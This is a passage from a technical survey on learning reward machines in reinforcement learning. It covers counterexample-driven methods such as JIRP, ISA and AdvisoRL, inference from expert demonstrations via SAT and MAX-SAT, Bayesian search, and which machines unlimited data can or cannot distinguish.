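Both conditions matter. The shortest delivery takes four moves, so with three-move episodes the agent would never see a reward, and the learner would keep the all-zero machine forever. Without minimality, nothing limits the size of the hypothesis. A learner could respond to each counterexample by adding a branch to a prefix tree and predicting 0 for everything else. It would then get a new counterexample whenever the agent delivered coffee by a route with a new sequence of labels. State merging doesn't ensure a minimal machine either, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails when they use it.

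The agent must also keep exploring, which the random actions ensure. Otherwise, it could settle on one route and never record the walk that contradicts its machine.

Convergence also applies only to the environment in which the agent trains. In the building with a single corridor, JIRP would keep the one-node machine and learn an optimal policy for that building.

### Experiments with JIRP

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP in the driving task described earlier, on four office tasks and on four crafting tasks in a grid modelled on Minecraft. They ran each experiment ten times and compared JIRP with two baselines. One is Q-learning with a yes/no variable for each event that records whether it has ever occurred. The other is hierarchical reinforcement learning, which trains a separate controller to reach each event and a higher-level controller to choose among them.

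| Setting | Steps per episode | JIRP reaches the optimum within | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 | 100,000 steps | near zero for up to 2 million steps |
| Office | 1,000 | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimum within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft | 400 | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimum within 600,000 steps |

(The paper's introduction gives 60% for Minecraft as well.)

These runs used state merging, so the convergence theorem does not cover them, but they show that the loop can still work well. The comparison with the baselines is less informative, because the yes/no variables cannot represent some of the tasks. A variable that records whether the car has ever stopped does not show whether it has stopped once or twice at the current intersection. In one office task, the agent must visit the office, fetch coffee, return to the office and then go to the mail room. The variables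 for office and coffee are both already on when the agent picks up the coffee, so returning to the office does not change them. The results therefore show that having the wrong memory hurts performance, but not how JIRP compares with a flexible learned memory such as a recurrent neural network.

### Learning from success and failure

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2019), in *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar loop, called ISA, that uses the outcome of each episode instead of the full sequence of rewards. A subgoal automaton is a reward machine with one special node for success and another for failure. It outputs 1 on reaching the success node and 0 otherwise. ISA sorts its traces into three kinds:

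- a goal trace ends in success and must lead to the success node;
- a dead-end trace ends in failure, for instance when the agent steps on a decoration, and must lead to the failure node;
- an incomplete trace has reached neither outcome and must lead to neither node.

Incomplete traces prevent the automaton from reaching its success state too early. In the coffee task, an agent that reaches the office without coffee produces an incomplete trace, which rules out a direct transition from the start state to the success state on *office* alone.

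ISA fits the automaton with ILASP, a system that learns logical rules from examples. ILASP looks for the smallest number of nodes that can fit the examples, given a limit on the number of transitions between any two nodes. ISA checks the automaton after every step and ends the episode at the first contradiction, whereas JIRP compares whole traces afterwards. This design limits ISA to tasks with a single final reward.

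Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method and tested it on sets of 50 randomly generated office grids. Over 20 runs, the final automaton for delivering coffee took an average of 8.7 stored traces and 0.4 seconds of total fitting time, while the one for visiting four locations in order took 54.9 traces and 163 seconds. The resulting policies earned about as much reward as policies trained with a handwritten automaton. Irrelevant events slow the loop. In the 2019 experiments, limiting the events to those the task needs cut the number of traces for delivering coffee and mail by 46% and the fitting time by 92%.

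Each refit normally erases what the agent has learned, since the old Q-values belong to nodes that may no longer exist. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared two ways of reducing this loss. One is to train a separate policy for each condition on a transition, such as "reach the coffee machine". These policies survive a refit because the same conditions tend to reappear in the next automaton, so the agent only has to relearn how to choose among them. In a sample run on the coffee task, an agent trained this way recovered faster from a refit than one that lost all its Q-values. However, the combined policy may remain suboptimal even in the long run, because the agent pursues one condition at a time without considering what comes after it.

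The other way is reward shaping, which adds an extra reward for progress through the automaton. Each node u gets a potential Φ(u), equal to the number of nodes minus the distance from u to the success node. A move from u to u′ earns an extra γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The coffee automaton has four nodes, for the start, coffee in hand, success and failure. If distance means the longest path without loops, the first three have potentials 2, 3 and 4. With γ = 0.99, picking up coffee earns an extra 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97.

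The effect of shaping depends on how distance is defined. In some of the grids, the coffee machine and the office share a cell, so the automaton also has a direct transition from start to success. If distance is the shortest path, the start and the state after picking up coffee both have a potential of 3. Picking up coffee then earns 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03, a small penalty for a correct step. Shaping by the longest path led to faster convergence on the coffee task and on the coffee-and-mail task. With both forms of shaping, counterexamples also appeared earlier, which left more time to learn after the last refit.

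### The agent as its own teacher

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) avoid having to choose events by using automata that read raw states and actions. They learn a separate automaton for each type of reward, and each automaton accepts the histories that earn its reward. One version of their method collects enough rewarded traces, then applies state merging to all the traces so far, rewarded or not. This version keeps the uneventful walks that JIRP discards, but Gaon and Brafman prove no convergence result for it.

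Another version uses Angluin's query scheme, with the agent as the teacher. The agent checks whether a history earns a reward by trying to reproduce it. It tests a proposed automaton by searching its stored traces for a counterexample, and keeps exploring if it finds none. Gaon and Brafman prove that this version converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action with some minimum probability.

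Their proof assumes that each attempt to reproduce a history has some chance of success, but a history that jumps between distant cells can never be reproduced. In practice, the agent gives up after a fixed number of attempts and records the history as unrewarded. If the history is impossible, this record never conflicts with a real reward, but the automaton may need extra nodes, which are spurious memory, to represent which moves are possible. If it is possible but rare, the record may be wrong. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues consider such errors likely in large environments, but they also think that including impossible histories can help by stopping the automaton from generalising too far.

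### Advice that may be wrong

A designer who cannot write down the whole machine may still know part of it. Neider, Gaglione and colleagues extend JIRP to use such knowledge in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*. In their algorithm, AdvisoRL, a piece of advice is an automaton that accepts the label sequences that could earn a positive reward and rules out all others. For the coffee task, a designer might advise that only sequences containing *coffee* can earn a reward. AdvisoRL adds the advice to the SAT formula, so the solver considers only machines that respect it. If the agent receives a positive reward that the advice rules out, the algorithm discards the advice and refits the machine.

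Neider and colleagues tested this on an office grid where the agent must visit locations b, d, b, and g in that order. They gave the algorithm increasingly long parts of the sequence and ran each version 30 times.

| Advice | Median steps to an optimal policy | Median total fitting time | Average number of refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 454,500 | 149.0 s | 6.1 |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 s | 5.0 |
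| b, d | 189,000 | 1.7 s | 3.2 |
| b, d, b | 144,000 | 0.7 s | 2.3 |
| b, d, b, g | 142,500 | 0.5 s | 2.0 |

Advice that named only the first location cut the fitting time by about 90% and the number of steps by about a third. Advice that named only the final location, g, also reduced the number of steps but increased the fitting time. Neider and colleagues report that the algorithm quickly discarded incorrect advice and still reached an optimal policy, but they give no figures for this.

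Advice also helped in a task where the loop fails for a different reason. A simulated taxi must pick up a passenger at one location and drop them off at another. One of the events is "at the destination with the passenger", which occurs exactly when the taxi succeeds, so a machine that rewards this event is never contradicted. But the machine doesn't record whether the passenger is on board, and without advice the taxi never reached the optimal reward. Advice that mentioned the empty pick-up location led the solver to add a node for "passenger collected", and the taxi then learned the task.

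Recent work keeps this loop but changes how or when the machine is refit. The methods of Corazza and colleagues (2025) and Wu and colleagues (2025), described earlier, refit the machine in new ways. When labels are unreliable, a single contradiction may come from a wrong label, so Parac and colleagues (2026) refit only when the average prediction error passes a threshold.

### When the first reward never comes

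This kind of loop cannot learn the task until the agent has succeeded once. Before the first coffee delivery, every recorded reward is 0, and the one-node machine that always predicts 0 fits all of them. So JIRP does not refit the machine, the Q-values stay at zero, and the agent acts at random, without memory.

In the small coffee example, this phase is short. Random moves produce the four-move delivery at the start of an episode with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, and longer routes add to the chance of success. That chance shrinks quickly as tasks get longer. If random wandering reaches each next location in time with probability 0.1, a tour of four locations succeeds about once in 10,000 episodes. With the correct machine, the agent could learn each leg of the tour separately, since every move updates the tables of all the nodes. But JIRP can't infer that machine until the agent has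 completed the whole tour by chance, which is the hardest part of the exploration.

Penalties contradict the all-zero machine, but they only give information about failure. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues observed that when dead ends were frequent, the learner kept refining the paths to the failure node. ISA therefore doesn't fit its first automaton until the agent has reached the goal once.

Including easier versions of the task is a practical way to get a first success. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues train on many grids at once partly for this reason. The agent can reach the goal early in a grid where the coffee machine is close to the office, then use the resulting automaton in harder grids. The variety also makes the automaton less likely to omit the memory of having picked up coffee, because some grids let the agent reach the office without it. Reward shaping helps only after the first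 success, since it needs an automaton to define progress.

Exploration bonuses reward the agent for trying unfamiliar actions, so they don't need an automaton. Gaon and Brafman combine their automata with R-max, an algorithm that treats every rarely tried action as if it earned the highest possible reward. But when the machine has only one node, R-max counts how often the agent has tried each action in each cell, regardless of what came before. Once the agent has tried every action in every cell, it has no more incentive to explore, even if it has never visited the locations in the right order. A bonus for new sequences of events would avoid this, but the agent would have far more possibilities to explore. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2019) left designing exploration strategies for automaton learning to future work.

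The advice that AdvisoRL accepts can't end the stall by itself, because it only specifies which sequences may earn a reward, and a machine that always predicts 0 satisfies any such advice. The savings in the table above come from choosing better machines after the first reward. But a designer could start the loop with a guessed machine and use shaping to guide the agent through its nodes.

Demonstrations offer a more direct remedy if somebody records that they succeeded. Adding cnno → 0001 to the store before training gives JIRP its first counterexample without the agent having to find it, and the agent's own failed visits to the office soon add contrasting traces that earn no reward. The loop can then infer that coffee matters before the agent has made a delivery. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Neider and colleagues tested this, so the argument rests on how the algorithm works. A misleading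 demonstration should do limited harm. If the expert always collected mail as well as coffee, the first two-node machine might track mail instead. The agent would then bring mail to the office, receive 0, and record the trace that contradicts the machine.

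## Inferring the machine from demonstrations without rewards

A log of an expert's behaviour contains evidence about memory even if nobody recorded any rewards. Suppose somebody records every step of a courier who fetches coffee for the office all day. In one cell, the courier sometimes turns towards the coffee machine and sometimes towards the office. If the choice depends on whether they have just been to the coffee machine, they must be remembering that visit.

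In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. It needs the labels and the expert's actions, but not rewards or a list of which past events matter.

### Different actions, different nodes

Shehab and colleagues assume that the expert knows the current node u of the true reward machine and chooses actions with probabilities π(a | s, u). An observer can't see u. The observer can still record how the expert acts in each state s after each sequence of labels σ. These probabilities make up the prefix tree policy, π(a | s, σ). The two are linked by

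π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ*(u₀, σ)),

where δ*(u₀, σ) is the node that the machine reaches after reading σ from its initial node. If two label sequences lead to the same node, the right-hand side is the same for both. So if the expert acts differently in the same state after two sequences, those sequences must lead to different nodes. Such a pair of sequences is a negative example.

In the coffee task, take the cell (4,6), which has the coffee machine one step to its left and the office two steps below. Let the task continue after each delivery, so that the expert goes back for another cup. As before, c, o and n stand for coffee, office and an empty step. Shehab and colleagues label states, so the starting cell contributes an n of its own. The probabilities here are invented:

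| Labels so far | Walk | Left | Down | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | just started | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| nnn | one step right and back | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ncn | to the coffee machine and back | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ncnnonn | coffee, delivery and back | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The sequence ncn forms a negative example with each of the other three. The expert acts identically after n and nnn, but this doesn't prove that they lead to the same node, since two nodes can call for the same actions in one cell and different actions elsewhere. As with recorded rewards, the preference for a small machine merges their nodes.

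Two of these pairs rule out most of the 64 possible two-node transition structures for three labels. The pair n and ncn leaves 16, and adding the pair ncn and ncnnonn leaves 8. Half of those 8 switch nodes on every empty step, like the machines that counted steps in the JIRP example. A designer who knows that the time spent on each stage doesn't matter can exclude them by requiring the machine to be non-stuttering, which means that if a label has just moved the machine to a node, repeating the label keeps it there. Only 27 of the 64 structures meet this condition. The first pair reduces them to 3, and the second leaves only the two-node reward machine described earlier for the coffee task.

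### The algorithm

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Tabulate the prefix tree policy for all label sequences up to a chosen length, called the depth.
2. Collect every negative example in the table.
3. Search for a machine with one node that separates all the negative examples, and add a node until a SAT solver finds a solution.
4. Combine this machine with the environment, and give each product state the action probabilities that the expert showed there.
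5. Use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find reward outputs that make those probabilities optimal.

The SAT formula in step 3 uses the same true/false variables for transitions as the search over recorded rewards. It has four kinds of constraint:

- determinism: a node and a label lead to at most one next node;
- full specification: they lead to at least one;
- separation: the two sequences in each negative example end at different nodes;
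- non-stuttering, which is optional.

To express separation, Shehab and colleagues write the transitions for each label as a matrix of zeros and ones. The starting vector has a 1 for the initial node and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the matrix for each label in turn gives a vector with a 1 for the final node. With the correct coffee machine, n leaves the vector at (1, 0), while ncn takes it to (1, 0), then (0, 1), then (0, 1). The constraint requires that the two final vectors never have a 1 in the same place.

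The formula contains no rewards. Steps 1 to 3 require only that the expert's behaviour depends on the past through the nodes of some machine. The learner doesn't need to know how likely each action is to succeed, and the expert doesn't need to be good at the task. For example, a courier who always takes a needlessly long corridor still reveals whether they remember the coffee.

Step 5 needs more. Here the expert must maximize the expected discounted sum of the reward plus λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, a measure of how random they are. The optimal policy then satisfies

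λ log π(a | s, u) = Q(s, u, a) − V(s, u),

where Q is the value of taking action a and V is the value of the product state, both including the entropy bonus. Better actions are more likely, but every action keeps some probability. In the invented table, the expert prefers left to down by 0.85 to 0.05, which corresponds to a difference in value of ln 17, or about 2.8, when λ = 1.

Many rewards fit the same action probabilities, because a suitable reward can match almost any choice of V. Restricting the reward to one number per node and label removes most of this freedom. On the 12 by 9 grid, the two-node coffee machine has 6 unknown outputs and 216 unknown values of V, but the policy gives 864 equations, one for each product state and action. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for tasks of fixed length, the rewards that explain a policy form an affine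 set, which is a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. Each restriction on the reward shrinks this set and can leave it empty. An empty set is likely when the action probabilities are estimates, because small errors make the equations inconsistent, and the learner must then settle for an approximate fit.

### The patrol experiment

Shehab and colleagues first tested the algorithm with the expert's exact probabilities. The environment was a 4 by 4 grid divided into four rooms, A to D, and the agent sometimes slipped into a neighbouring cell. The task was to visit the rooms in order, and the true machine had four nodes.

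At depth 6, the solver found exactly six solutions, all of them the true machine with its nodes renamed. The initial node is fixed, and the other three can be named in 3! = 6 ways. The proof that a finite depth is always enough gives a depth of 256 for this task, far more than the experiment needed.

The non-stuttering constraint made the search take much less computation without changing the answer. Under this constraint, the sequences AAABC and ABC always lead to the same node, so the algorithm can keep only the shortest version of each negative example.

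| | Negative examples | SAT solving time |
|---|---|---|
| With non-stuttering | 7,264 | 0.81 s |
| Without non-stuttering | 168,341 | 6.97 s |

Most of the saving came before the solver started, in translating the negative examples into constraints.

The layout of the environment also affects the depth the algorithm needs. In another version, a hallway H separates the rooms, so the shortest sequence that reaches the last node is AHBHC instead of ABC. The grid has only nine cells, but the algorithm needed depth 9 and 241,435 negative examples to recover the machine.

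### From exact probabilities to recorded behaviour

A real observer has a finite set of demonstrations and must estimate the probabilities by counting. The estimate of π(a | s, σ) is the number of times the expert took action a in state s after σ, divided by the number of visits to s after σ. The estimates for two sequences almost never match exactly, even when the true probabilities are equal. If the expert went left 17 times out of 20 after n and 16 out of 20 after nnn, a strict comparison would put the two sequences at different nodes.

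Shehab and colleagues therefore accept a negative example only if the difference is too large to be a likely accident. For a state s and two sequences, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of visits. Add up the absolute differences between the two estimated probabilities over all the actions, and let ε be half of this total. The probability that estimate j is more than ε away from the truth, measured in the same way, is at most

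δⱼ = (2^|A| − 2) · exp(−nⱼε²/2),

where |A| is the number of actions. If both estimates are closer than that, the true distributions must differ. The algorithm accepts the pair if δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ α in at least one state, for a threshold α that the user chooses.

Suppose the estimates for n and ncn match the invented table. The total difference is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so ε = 0.8. With four actions and 20 visits after each sequence, each δ is 14 · exp(−6.4), or about 0.023. Their sum is about 0.047, just below α = 0.05, so the test passes. With 19 visits, the test would fail. Weaker preferences require far more data. If the total difference were 0.2, the test would need 1,266 visits after each sequence.

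The bound holds for a value of ε fixed in advance, but here ε comes from the same data, and the algorithm repeats the test for many pairs in many states. The threshold α is therefore not the share of accepted pairs that will be wrong.

Too little data leaves some true differences undetected, so there are fewer constraints and more machines fit. In a block-stacking task, the number of solutions fell from 24 with 1,000 demonstrations to 2 with a million.

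### Tolerating wrong pairs

A single wrong pair can leave the SAT search with no solution or add spurious memory to the machine. Suppose chance variation leads the algorithm to accept n and nnn as a negative example. In every non-stuttering machine these sequences lead to the same node, so no solution exists at any size. If the wrong pair is ncn and ncncn, a solution exists, but it needs extra nodes to distinguish one visit to the coffee machine from two.

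The remedy is weighted MAX-SAT, a variant of SAT in which some constraints are compulsory and others optional. Shehab and colleagues keep determinism, full specification and non-stuttering compulsory, and look for a machine that satisfies as many of the separation constraints as possible. The solver then drops the constraints from a few wrong pairs when they conflict with those from a larger number of correct pairs.

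With this change, a one-node machine satisfies all the compulsory constraints, so designers can no longer choose the size by adding nodes until a solution exists, as they could in the strict version. They have to set the number of nodes themselves or decide how many extra separations justify another node.

### The robot-arm experiment

The hardest test with a known answer used a simulated two-joint arm that had to touch blue, yellow and red targets in that order. Shehab and colleagues trained the expert by reinforcement learning to reach whichever target was active, and switched to the next target each time the arm touched the current one. The expert therefore never used a reward machine, although its behaviour followed one.

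They allowed five torque levels at each joint, which gives 25 actions, and divided the joint angles and speeds into about 17.4 million states. The data consisted of 1 million trajectories of 160 steps.

| Threshold α | Accepted pairs | Share wrong | Wrong pairs | MAX-SAT solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,472 | 1.90% | about 28 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1,193 | 1.67% | about 20 | 4 |
| 0.00001 | 882 | 1.36% | about 12 | 4 |

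Plain SAT found no solution at any of these thresholds. MAX-SAT found four solutions, made up of two different machines with two namings each. Shehab and colleagues then used the true machine to remove the wrong pairs and got the same solutions. This shows that MAX-SAT handled the errors correctly and that the remaining ambiguity comes from missing evidence. It also implies that one of the two machines is the true one, because the true machine satisfies every correct pair.

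The data contain 160 million steps, a lot for such a short task, but only about nine per state on average. With 25 actions and α = 0.001, the test needs at least 50 visits to a state after each of the two sequences, even if the expert's actions never overlap. The algorithm therefore relies on the few states that the arm visits often, and most of the steps contribute nothing to the comparison.

### Learning the labels as well

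All of this assumes that somebody has already defined the events and can detect them. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab and colleagues, April 2026) drops that assumption. It replaces the prefix tree policy with a history policy, which gives the expert's action probabilities after each sequence of raw states. A negative example is now a pair of state sequences after which the expert acts differently in the same state.

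The SAT formula gains a variable for each pair of state and label, which is true if the state has that label. Each state must have exactly one label. The transition for a state is the one for the label the solver assigns to it, so the solver finds the labels and the machine together.

In the coffee task, the expert acts differently in (4,6) after the walk (4,6), (3,6), (4,6) than at the start. Suppose the machine has two nodes and is non-stuttering. If the label of (4,6) always led to the same node, both sequences would end there and the expert would act the same way. That label must therefore leave the node unchanged, and the label of (3,6) must move the machine from u₀ to u₁. The learner can thus infer from a single difference in behaviour that something relevant happens at (3,6), without being told about a coffee machine.

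On the patrol task, where the 16 cells were unlabelled, the solver returned 36 solutions at depth 9. They all describe the same machine and the same division of the grid into rooms, and differ only in how they name the nodes and labels. With the initial node fixed, the other three nodes can be named in 3! = 6 ways. The formula also fixes the label of the first cell, so the other three labels can be named in 6 ways too, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 solutions. The method gave the same result when the rooms had irregular shapes. In a warehouse task, it also recovered the pickup point, the drop-off point and a danger zone, with 12 solutions that differed only in naming.

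Working without labels is expensive. The patrol task had about 414 million negative examples at depth 9, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues grouped them by final state and sampled 5,000 from each group, and the solver still needed about two hours on average. (Choosing which histories to examine reduces this cost considerably.)

The experiments also used the expert's exact history policy. Estimating it from demonstrations would be harder than estimating a prefix tree policy, because many state sequences share one label sequence, so each state sequence appears less often. Shehab and colleagues leave finite data and continuous states to future work. The 36 solutions therefore show that behaviour can contain enough information to recover the labels, but not how many demonstrations that would take.

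### Bayesian inference over machines

Topper and colleagues score complete reward machines, outputs included, by how well each explains the expert's whole demonstration, rather than testing whether two histories lead to different nodes. The score combines a likelihood, which measures the fit to the data, with a prior, which favours simple machines.

For the likelihood, they assume that the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's optimal value under the candidate machine. β measures how reliably the expert picks the best action, and they set it to 50. For each candidate, the algorithm builds the product of the machine and the environment, computes Q, and runs the recorded labels through the machine to find its node at each step. It then multiplies the probabilities of the recorded actions.

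The cell (4,6) again serves as an example, with γ = 0.99, no walls in the way and an episode that ends at the first delivery. Under the correct machine, an expert without coffee who steps left can earn the reward on the fourth move, for a discounted value of 0.99³ = 0.970. Any other step delays the reward by two moves and lowers the value to 0.951. With β = 50, the expert goes left with probability 0.47 and in each other direction with probability 0.18. Under a one-node machine that rewards every visit to the office, the best step is down, and the probability of going left is only 0.18. Each recorded step to the left is therefore about 2.65 times as likely under the correct machine, and ten such steps together are about 17,000 times as likely.

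For the same expert, the confidence test of Shehab and colleagues would need 147 visits to this cell with coffee and 147 without to accept the pair at α = 0.05. The Bayesian method needs less data because it assumes much more about the expert and can combine weak evidence from many cells. If the assumed model of the expert is wrong, combining evidence this way quickly builds confidence in a wrong machine.

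The prior treats each transition separately. It gives a probability of 3/5 to staying at the same node and 3/4 to a reward of zero, and in each case divides the remaining probability equally among the alternatives. In a three-node machine, each of the other two nodes gets probability 1/5, so replacing a self-transition with a transition to another node makes the machine a third as likely under the prior.

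### Searching the space of machines

Even small tasks have millions of candidate machines, so Topper and colleagues search them with simulated annealing. This method moves between candidates and sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it escape local optima. It accepts worse candidates less often as a parameter called the temperature falls.

They changed the standard procedure in two ways. In early experiments, they altered one transition or reward at a time, and the search got stuck. They now change each entry with a probability that starts at one half and declines until only one or two entries change per step. They also apply the temperature T to the likelihood alone, and move from machine R₁ to machine R₂ with probability

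min(1, [P(D | R₂) / P(D | R₁)]^(1/T) · P(R₂) / P(R₁)),

where D is the demonstration. With β = 50, the likelihoods of similar machines can differ so much that the prior would otherwise have no influence.

The final choice between machines uses the lowest temperature, which is still above 1, and this weakens the evidence considerably. In the coffee experiment, the lowest temperature was 300, which shrinks the 17,000-fold advantage from ten steps to a factor of 1.03. About 340 such steps would be needed to outweigh the prior's threefold penalty for one extra move between nodes. Situations that the expert meets constantly provide enough steps, but rare ones may not, so the method favours machines that ignore rare situations. This may have contributed to the error on the recharging task, where the inferred machine omitted the rule about drying off.

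Topper and colleagues ran the search three times per task, kept the best machine, and trained an agent on it. They then compared the agent's average reward with the expert's.

| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 3 | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Weak and strong coffee | 4 | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

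In the last task, one coffee machine makes weak coffee, worth 1 on delivery, and another makes strong coffee, worth 2. The agent averaged 2.0, so it learned to deliver strong coffee every time, although the noisy expert often did not. An agent that copied the expert's actions would also have copied its mistakes.

The search returns a single machine, so the user wouldn't know if a different one scored nearly as well. The SAT approach can list every machine that fits, so the user can see the alternatives.

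### One or two demonstrations

An earlier paper, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021), also used the recharging task and reached a better result from much less data. It infers an automaton that accepts or rejects whole paths, which amounts to a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. It doesn't fix the number of nodes. Its score adds the length of the automaton's description to the "surprise" of the demonstrations (their negative log probability under a maximum-entropy expert).

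The algorithm starts with a candidate automaton and looks for a path that makes the expert's choices surprising. In the paper's example, wind pushes the agent into water, and the agent then detours to a drying tile instead of heading straight for the charger. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, the direct path would be a success, and the detour would be hard to explain. The algorithm therefore adds the direct path to a list of labelled examples as a presumed failure, and uses a SAT-based method to find small automata that fit the list. It repeats this process and keeps the candidates with the best scores, again using simulated annealing.

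The algorithm learned from two complete demonstrations that an agent that gets wet must dry off before recharging. When Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues told it in advance that the agent must recharge and avoid lava, it needed only one incomplete demonstration and found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. Topper and colleagues had missed the same rule with 1,000 runs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the earlier algorithm dealt only with success and failure, and both of its experiments included a demonstration in which the agent fell into the water and dried off. But it shows that one demonstration of the relevant situation can be more useful than hundreds that avoid it.

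*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) infers the machine from the expert's route rather than its choice of action. The method looks for an automaton whose nodes narrow down which label can come next. In direct coffee deliveries, an empty step can precede n, c or o. Adding a node for "coffee in hand" narrows this to n or c before the coffee is picked up and n or o afterwards. The method then infers the rewards by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the product states. It learned four office tasks, including coffee delivery and a patrol, on which two standard methods without memory failed.

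Saqur and colleagues made sure their demonstrations were optimal, and their criterion depends on this because it considers only which labels ever come next, regardless of how often. If a noisy expert occasionally enters the office without coffee or returns to the coffee machine with a full cup, all three labels can follow an empty step at both nodes. The extra node then no longer improves the prediction, even if the expert's action probabilities clearly differ between the nodes.

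### What each method assumes about the expert

| Method | Assumed behaviour | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Shehab and colleagues, known labels | Depends on the past only through the node; must also be maximum-entropy optimal to recover rewards | Labels; transition probabilities for the rewards |
| Shehab and colleagues, unknown labels | The same, with the exact history policy known | Limits on the numbers of nodes and labels |
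| Topper and colleagues | Better actions exponentially more likely, with a known β | Labels, transition probabilities, number of nodes, possible rewards |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | Maximum-entropy pursuit of a task that a path either completes or fails | Labels, transition probabilities |
| Saqur and colleagues | Near-optimal routes | Labels, a model of the environment, a limit on the number of nodes |

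The assumption that behaviour depends on the past only through the task's nodes is weaker than assuming optimality, but people can easily violate it. For example, a courier who habitually alternates between two equally short corridors acts differently in the same cell depending on which corridor they used last. If the labels record that corridor, the algorithm will correctly infer that the courier remembers it and add a node that the task doesn't need.

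Combining logs from several experts can lead the algorithm to infer memory that none of them uses. Suppose one courier always passes the mail room and walks around a pillar on the left, while another never passes the mail room and walks around it on the right. In the combined log, the direction at the pillar depends on whether the label *mail* has occurred. The algorithm would add a node to record the mail room visit, although neither courier's choice at the pillar depends on it. Fitting a machine to each courier's log separately would remove this negative example, but would leave fewer visits for each comparison.

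## What unlimited data can determine

In the robot-arm experiment, two machines fitted equally well, and more demonstrations might have ruled one out. Other ambiguities would remain however much data the learner had. To isolate these, suppose there is no sampling error, so the learner knows every reward or action probability that its kind of data can reveal.

### Four levels of equivalence

Two reward machines can count as the same in stricter or looser senses. The strictest sense is sameness up to renaming, where the machines can differ only in the names of their nodes.

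In a looser sense, two machines are the same if they give the same rewards on every label sequence. For example, we can split the "coffee in hand" node of the two-node coffee machine into two nodes, so that each empty step moves the machine from one to the other and the office gives a reward of 1 from both. The resulting three-node machine is not a renaming of the original, but no reward trace can reveal the split, because the nodes are hidden and the rewards are always the same. Preferring smaller machines removes the split. By a standard result in automata theory, the smallest machine that gives a particular set of rewards on all sequences is unique up to renaming.

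In a still looser sense, two machines are equivalent if they give the same rewards on every label sequence that the environment permits. Xu and colleagues point out that such machines may give different rewards on sequences that never occur. In one run of their driving experiment, JIRP's final machine looked different from the true one but gave the same reward on every sequence the car could produce. Choosing the smallest machine doesn't always settle which one to pick, since the two coffee machines that differ only in what happens after a delivery both have two nodes.

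The loosest sense is policy equivalence. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy, and so the same observable behaviour. This is true of any two machines that give the same rewards on all permitted sequences, and it can also be true of machines that give different rewards.

| Two machines are the same if | Data that can establish it |
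|---|---|
| they differ only in the names of nodes | no data alone; answers about every label sequence, plus a preference for the smallest machine |
| they give the same rewards on every label sequence | answers to queries about arbitrary sequences |
| they give the same rewards on permitted sequences | reward traces from an agent that keeps trying every action |
| they lead to the same optimal behaviour in the environment | demonstrations from an expert whose decision rule is known |

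Queries are powerful because a teacher can answer questions about sequences that the environment forbids. Xu and colleagues use a textbook bound, which implies that if two machines with m and n nodes differ at all, they differ on some sequence of at most m + n + 1 labels. For two-node machines with three labels, it is therefore enough to compare the 3⁵ = 243 sequences of length five. An agent in the environment can compare machines only on walks it can take, and the shortest walk that tells them apart may be much longer.

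### Logs from a fixed routine

We can learn less from reward traces if the agent that recorded them never tried certain actions. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) studies data collected under a fixed policy. In its models, an automaton's state determines the probability of each observation. Observations can include rewards, so the framework also covers reward machines.

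Their smallest example has two actions, *wait* and *run*. Waiting shows "left" or "right" with equal probability. In one model, running shows the first thing the agent saw. In the other, which has no memory, running shows "left" or "right" at random. If the agent in the log always waits, both models assign the same probability to every possible record, so by Bayes' rule a longer log never changes the odds between them.

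Both nodes that store the memory still appear in the log, each with probability one half. Visiting every node is therefore not enough, because the agent must also take an action there whose result depends on the memory. A robot that fetches coffee but never enters the office has the same problem. Its log covers both nodes of the coffee task's reward machine but doesn't show that having coffee changes what happens in the office.

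Murjani and Patel give an exact test for whether a log can distinguish two candidate models. The test runs both models in parallel on the same history and looks for a pair of automaton states where some action has different outcome probabilities. The log can distinguish the models only if the logging policy sometimes reaches such a pair and takes that action. When the policy can choose from the same actions after every history, a search through the pairs gives the answer in time proportional to the number of pairs, actions and observations. The search agreed with brute-force enumeration on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried. In three of their four test environments, even unlimited data from the logging policy could not distinguish the candidates. The test compares only two given models, and deciding whether a log identifies one machine among all possible machines remains an open problem.

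A maximum-entropy expert avoids this difficulty because it gives every action some probability. With unlimited demonstrations, every permitted walk eventually appears.

### How long the histories must be

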